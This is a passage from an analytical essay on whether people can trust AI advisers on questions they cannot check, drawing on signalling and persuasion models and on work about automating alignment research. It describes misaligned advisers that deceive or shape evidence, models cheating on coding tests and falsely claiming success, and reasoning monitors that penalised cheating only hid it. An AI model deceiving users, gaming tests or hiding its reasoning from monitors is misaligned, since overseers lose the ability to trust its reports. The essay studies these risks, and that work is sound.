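The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful but sees the same difficulty. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he asks whether AI systems could take over the work of making AI safe. He is fairly optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or mathematical proof, but less so about what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future. There, he writes, "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view, and … that's it." Some of these questions will eventually be answered, but too late for the person who has to judge the work now.

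The most similar recent argument comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next is safe. They argue that the plan depends on "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Physicists eventually corrected errors of judgement, such as the nineteenth-century belief in an ether that carried light, because experiments exposed them. But an overconfident safety assessment might come to light only after developers had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the agents aren't secretly working against their developers. They worry instead that training on human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to notice. So even a user who was sure that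 her adviser had no hidden aim would have reason to doubt its advice on these questions.

The argument's second and fourth premises need qualifying. A misaligned adviser could send any message, but it may have no incentive to send some of them. If a user suspects that her adviser wants AI systems to have more freedom to act, and asks it whether they should, she can rely on a "no" even at a low α. Advisers with a small, known bias also convey a good deal without proof or feedback. A quota can discipline an advocate without feedback, but nobody could set one for contested moral claims, because nobody knows what share of them is true.

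A lack of feedback also doesn't raise the α she needs. The thresholds of 4/7 and 0.7 in the proposal example apply to a single decision, whether or not she later learns how it turned out. The argument therefore depends mainly on its fifth premise.

### Why more messages may not help

Asking for more evidence and longer explanations may not help a user who can't check an answer. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that she may never learn the truth, even from an endless series of messages.

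In their model, the answer to a question is either 1 or 0. The adviser sees an endless series of clues, each with, say, a 75 per cent chance of being correct, and sends a message of 1 or 0 after each clue. An aligned adviser passes on its clues, so 75 per cent of its messages are 1s if the answer is 1, and 25 per cent if the answer is 0. An advocate for 1 ignores its clues and randomly sends 1 75 per cent of the time. A user who receives 75 per cent 1s can't tell whether an aligned adviser is reporting that the answer is 1 or an advocate is sending 1s regardless of the answer.

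Suppose she initially gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.3, and α is 0.5. After an endless series of messages, 75 per cent of them 1s, she gives it a probability of 0.46, the same as after a single recommendation from a possible advocate in the proposal example. The long series reveals what the adviser wants her to believe, as the single recommendation did.

A hostile adviser reverses every clue. Suppose two users start with even odds on the answer, but one puts α at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Both assign the remaining probability to a hostile adviser. When 75 per cent of the messages are 1s, the first user becomes 80 per cent sure that the answer is 1, and the second becomes 80 per cent sure that it is 0. Both have read the same messages and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and further messages won't bring them closer.

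Cheng and Hsiaw then let users pay to learn the true answer before they act. The same kinds of adviser can still mislead, because the users who trust the adviser most don't check. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and a check costs 0.1. A user who started with even odds and an α of 0.95 is 95 per cent sure after hearing from an aligned adviser or an advocate. She expects to lose only 0.05 by not checking, so she doesn't check. Other users do check, but the adviser faces no penalty when they catch it misleading them, so it has no reason to change what it says.

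The results improve, though not always, if the adviser cares about its reputation once the truth is known. Advocates and hostile advisers with weak motives then tell the truth. Some with stronger motives stop imitating an aligned adviser but don't become truthful, which leaves only babbling. Reputation can't help if the truth never comes out. Cheng and Hsiaw also consider a policymaker who trusts the adviser less than its users do. In some cases, her best choice is to allow it only one message. A hostile adviser with one mistaken clue may accidentally point users to the right answer, but its mistakes average out over an endless series.

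### Persuading people with facts they already know

An argument about ethics often proposes a way of looking at facts that both sides accept, without adding new ones. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies this kind of persuasion. In its model, the adviser can't change or hide the evidence but can offer an interpretation of it. The receiver adopts whichever interpretation makes the evidence most likely given her prior beliefs.

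In an example from the 2019 working paper, an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. She initially thinks that every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. If the rate has stayed the same throughout, as it has in this example, she should give the sixth startup a 57 per cent chance of success. The entrepreneur tells her that the first two don't count, because something changed after them. If that were true, the chance would be 80 per cent.

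The false account also fits the record better. These five results, in this order, have a probability of 1.7 per cent if the rate never changed and 8.3 per cent if it changed after the second startup. So the investor adopts the false account even though she has also heard the true one. Checking the facts wouldn't help her, because the entrepreneur has stated them all correctly.

A persuader is limited because an interpretation that makes the evidence unsurprising gives the receiver little reason to change her mind, while one that would change it a lot may fit too badly for her to accept. Wrong interpretations persuade best when the true one fits poorly, as when the evidence is largely random. More evidence can then make the receiver easier to mislead, because it contains more chance patterns for a wrong interpretation to explain.

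Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily bring out the truth either. A rival could tell the investor that special circumstances guaranteed each of the five results, so they are no evidence about the sixth. This account fits the record perfectly, and if she is willing to consider it, her estimate returns to 50 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to produce such overfitted accounts, which leave people close to what they believed before. A user who listens to two AI systems argue about how to interpret the same facts might therefore change her beliefs very little.

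These receivers are less careful than the Bayesian ones in the earlier games. They can't come up with their own interpretations, and they don't account for the fact that the persuader chose one after seeing the evidence. Making them more suspicious of biased persuaders weakens the results without overturning them. A better defence would be to list the possibilities beforehand. If the investor had given a 10 per cent chance to a change in the success rate, spread equally over the four points where it could have happened, Bayes' rule would give her an estimate of 61 per cent instead of 80. But she would have to think of those possibilities before the entrepreneur spoke. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who supplies interpretations before knowing what the receiver will observe. An AI that teaches its user how to think about a subject could influence her in this way long before she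 asks it for a verdict.

### Carrying trust over from questions with known answers

The most direct reply to the fifth premise is that a system that answers checkable questions honestly will probably answer the others honestly too. Carlsmith suggests testing this in stages. Developers could train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still judge, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't judge. He adds that this method doesn't work on a system that deliberately shapes the evidence. However many good answers such a system gives, α doesn't change, as with the adviser that behaves well only in tests.

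If the AI isn't deliberately deceptive, the evidence is more informative, but the AI may still behave differently when a task is harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. They also warn that a training task can resemble the real one without measuring the same thing. For example, a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing better ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it has learned to predict the wrong thing.

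Developers can do better by using questions that the user can't check but somebody else can. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, and research problems solved after the model's training data ends. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. If a tenth of the questions that looked uncheckable were secretly of this kind, q would be 0.1 instead of 0, and a penalty of 9 would again deter a lie worth 1. But the adviser must not be able to tell which questions these are. A tester can plant a bad inference in an essay on animal suffering and see whether the adviser points it out, but can't test the adviser's view of how much the suffering counts, because nobody knows the answer. These tests therefore give better grounds for trusting an adviser's reasoning on such subjects than for trusting its conclusions.

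### Splitting the question into steps

People who can't check a whole answer at once might still be able to check it piece by piece. AI debate is meant to make this possible by having the judge assess only the disputed step. Carlsmith doubts that this will always be enough. For example, he doesn't expect a large team of untrained online workers to succeed in judging new research in string theory, even if they divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it.

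Some steps may also need as much judgement as the original question. In a safety assessment, for example, someone might have to judge how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. Splitting the task still helps if people judge each step more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they do.

They see a further problem in combining the pieces. Suppose a user gives a proposal a 30 per cent chance of being good and reads ten favourable reports, each twice as likely if the proposal is good as if it is bad. If the reports are independent, her belief should rise to 99.8 per cent. If they all rest on the same assumption, so that one favourable report guarantees the other nine, they count as a single report and her belief should rise only to 46 per cent. She would adopt the proposal in the first case and decline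 it in the second, although each report is equally sound in both. AI-written reports are especially likely to share assumptions, because the same model may have written all of them.

A claim that an analysis has a flaw is easier to verify than a claim that it has none. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of asking an AI whether an analysis is missing an important idea. The user can usually confirm that an idea the AI names is missing, but if the AI says the analysis looks good, she can't confirm that nothing is missing. On hard questions, an AI adviser is therefore more useful as a critic than as a source of approval. A misaligned AI could still mislead her by pointing out real flaws only in the arguments it wants her to reject.

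### Inspecting the model's reasoning

A user who can't judge an answer may still learn how the system arrived at it. If she knew it was trying its hardest to tell the truth, she could justify a high α without feedback on the answer. Suppose a monitor that examines a system's reasoning flags 80 per cent of misaligned advisers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. A clean result then raises α from 0.5 to 0.83, which is above both thresholds in the proposal example. Developers could estimate these error rates on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned, though a monitor that catches those may miss other misaligned models.

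In 2026, reading a model's written reasoning still often exposes bad intentions, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that such methods may not work on systems more capable than people. The method works only while the reasoning isn't itself a message to the user. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning becomes cheap talk too. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a model for displaying bad intentions in its reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. Developers can avoid this by not training on what they find in the reasoning, but then they leave behaviour they know about uncorrected.

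Finding no sign of deception in a system's reasoning would also not rule out the other worry of Bowkis and colleagues, that a sincere system can repeat errors its trainers approved of.

### The user's own judgement

People judge philosophical arguments without experiments. A user can judge the AI's arguments the same way and give no weight to its endorsement, so that α no longer matters. Carlsmith accepts that human thinking provides some evidence about such questions, but points to the persistent disagreement among people who have thought about them carefully.

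The AI chooses which arguments the user sees, which makes its advice harder for her to judge. Suppose she spots the flaw in 90 per cent of bad arguments. If she read ten bad arguments for the same conclusion and judged each independently, there would be a 65 per cent chance that she missed the flaw in at least one. An adviser that could predict her reactions would show her only an argument whose flaw she would miss. Her success rate on arguments written by people who can't predict her so well is therefore a poor guide to how often she will spot the flaws in the AI's. She can partly protect herself, like the doctor with the X-ray, by recording her own view before she reads the advice, and by asking for the best arguments on the other side.

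Her judgement also fails when she can't follow the argument. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with physics nobody understands. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it and give up whatever AI systems can achieve only through ideas nobody understands. The first option isn't available for a moral question, because people can't see whether the answer worked.

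### When there may be no state to report

In every game so far, the state is fixed before the adviser speaks. People dispute whether some ethical questions have any such fixed answer. If a question has none, there is no truth for the adviser to report, and α, the probability that the adviser would report it truthfully, has no meaning.

One way to restore the state is to define it as what the user would conclude after long and careful reflection. An aligned adviser would then be one that reports this conclusion. But her conclusion may depend on which arguments she meets and in what order, and the adviser supplies many of them, so it could make its own prediction come true. In the repair game, by contrast, nothing the adviser says changes the cost of the repair.

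If a user knows her adviser's strategy, Bayes' rule keeps the adviser from misleading her on average. She loses this protection if she can't list every possibility and a message can introduce one to which she had given no probability. The receivers in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model lack this protection, and persuasion can leave them worse off on average than if they had kept their original interpretation. New arguments in philosophy often raise possibilities that nobody had considered, so a user who refused to be moved by them would miss much of what she could learn.

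The reasoning about incentives requires less information than the calculations do. An advocate that wants a laboratory to release a new model gains from saying that the release is morally acceptable, whether or not the question has a correct answer, and without checks it loses nothing by saying so. Calculating the thresholds for α requires the probability that the proposal is good and the amounts the user would gain if it is good or lose if it is bad. She may have neither for a moral question that she is still learning how to state.
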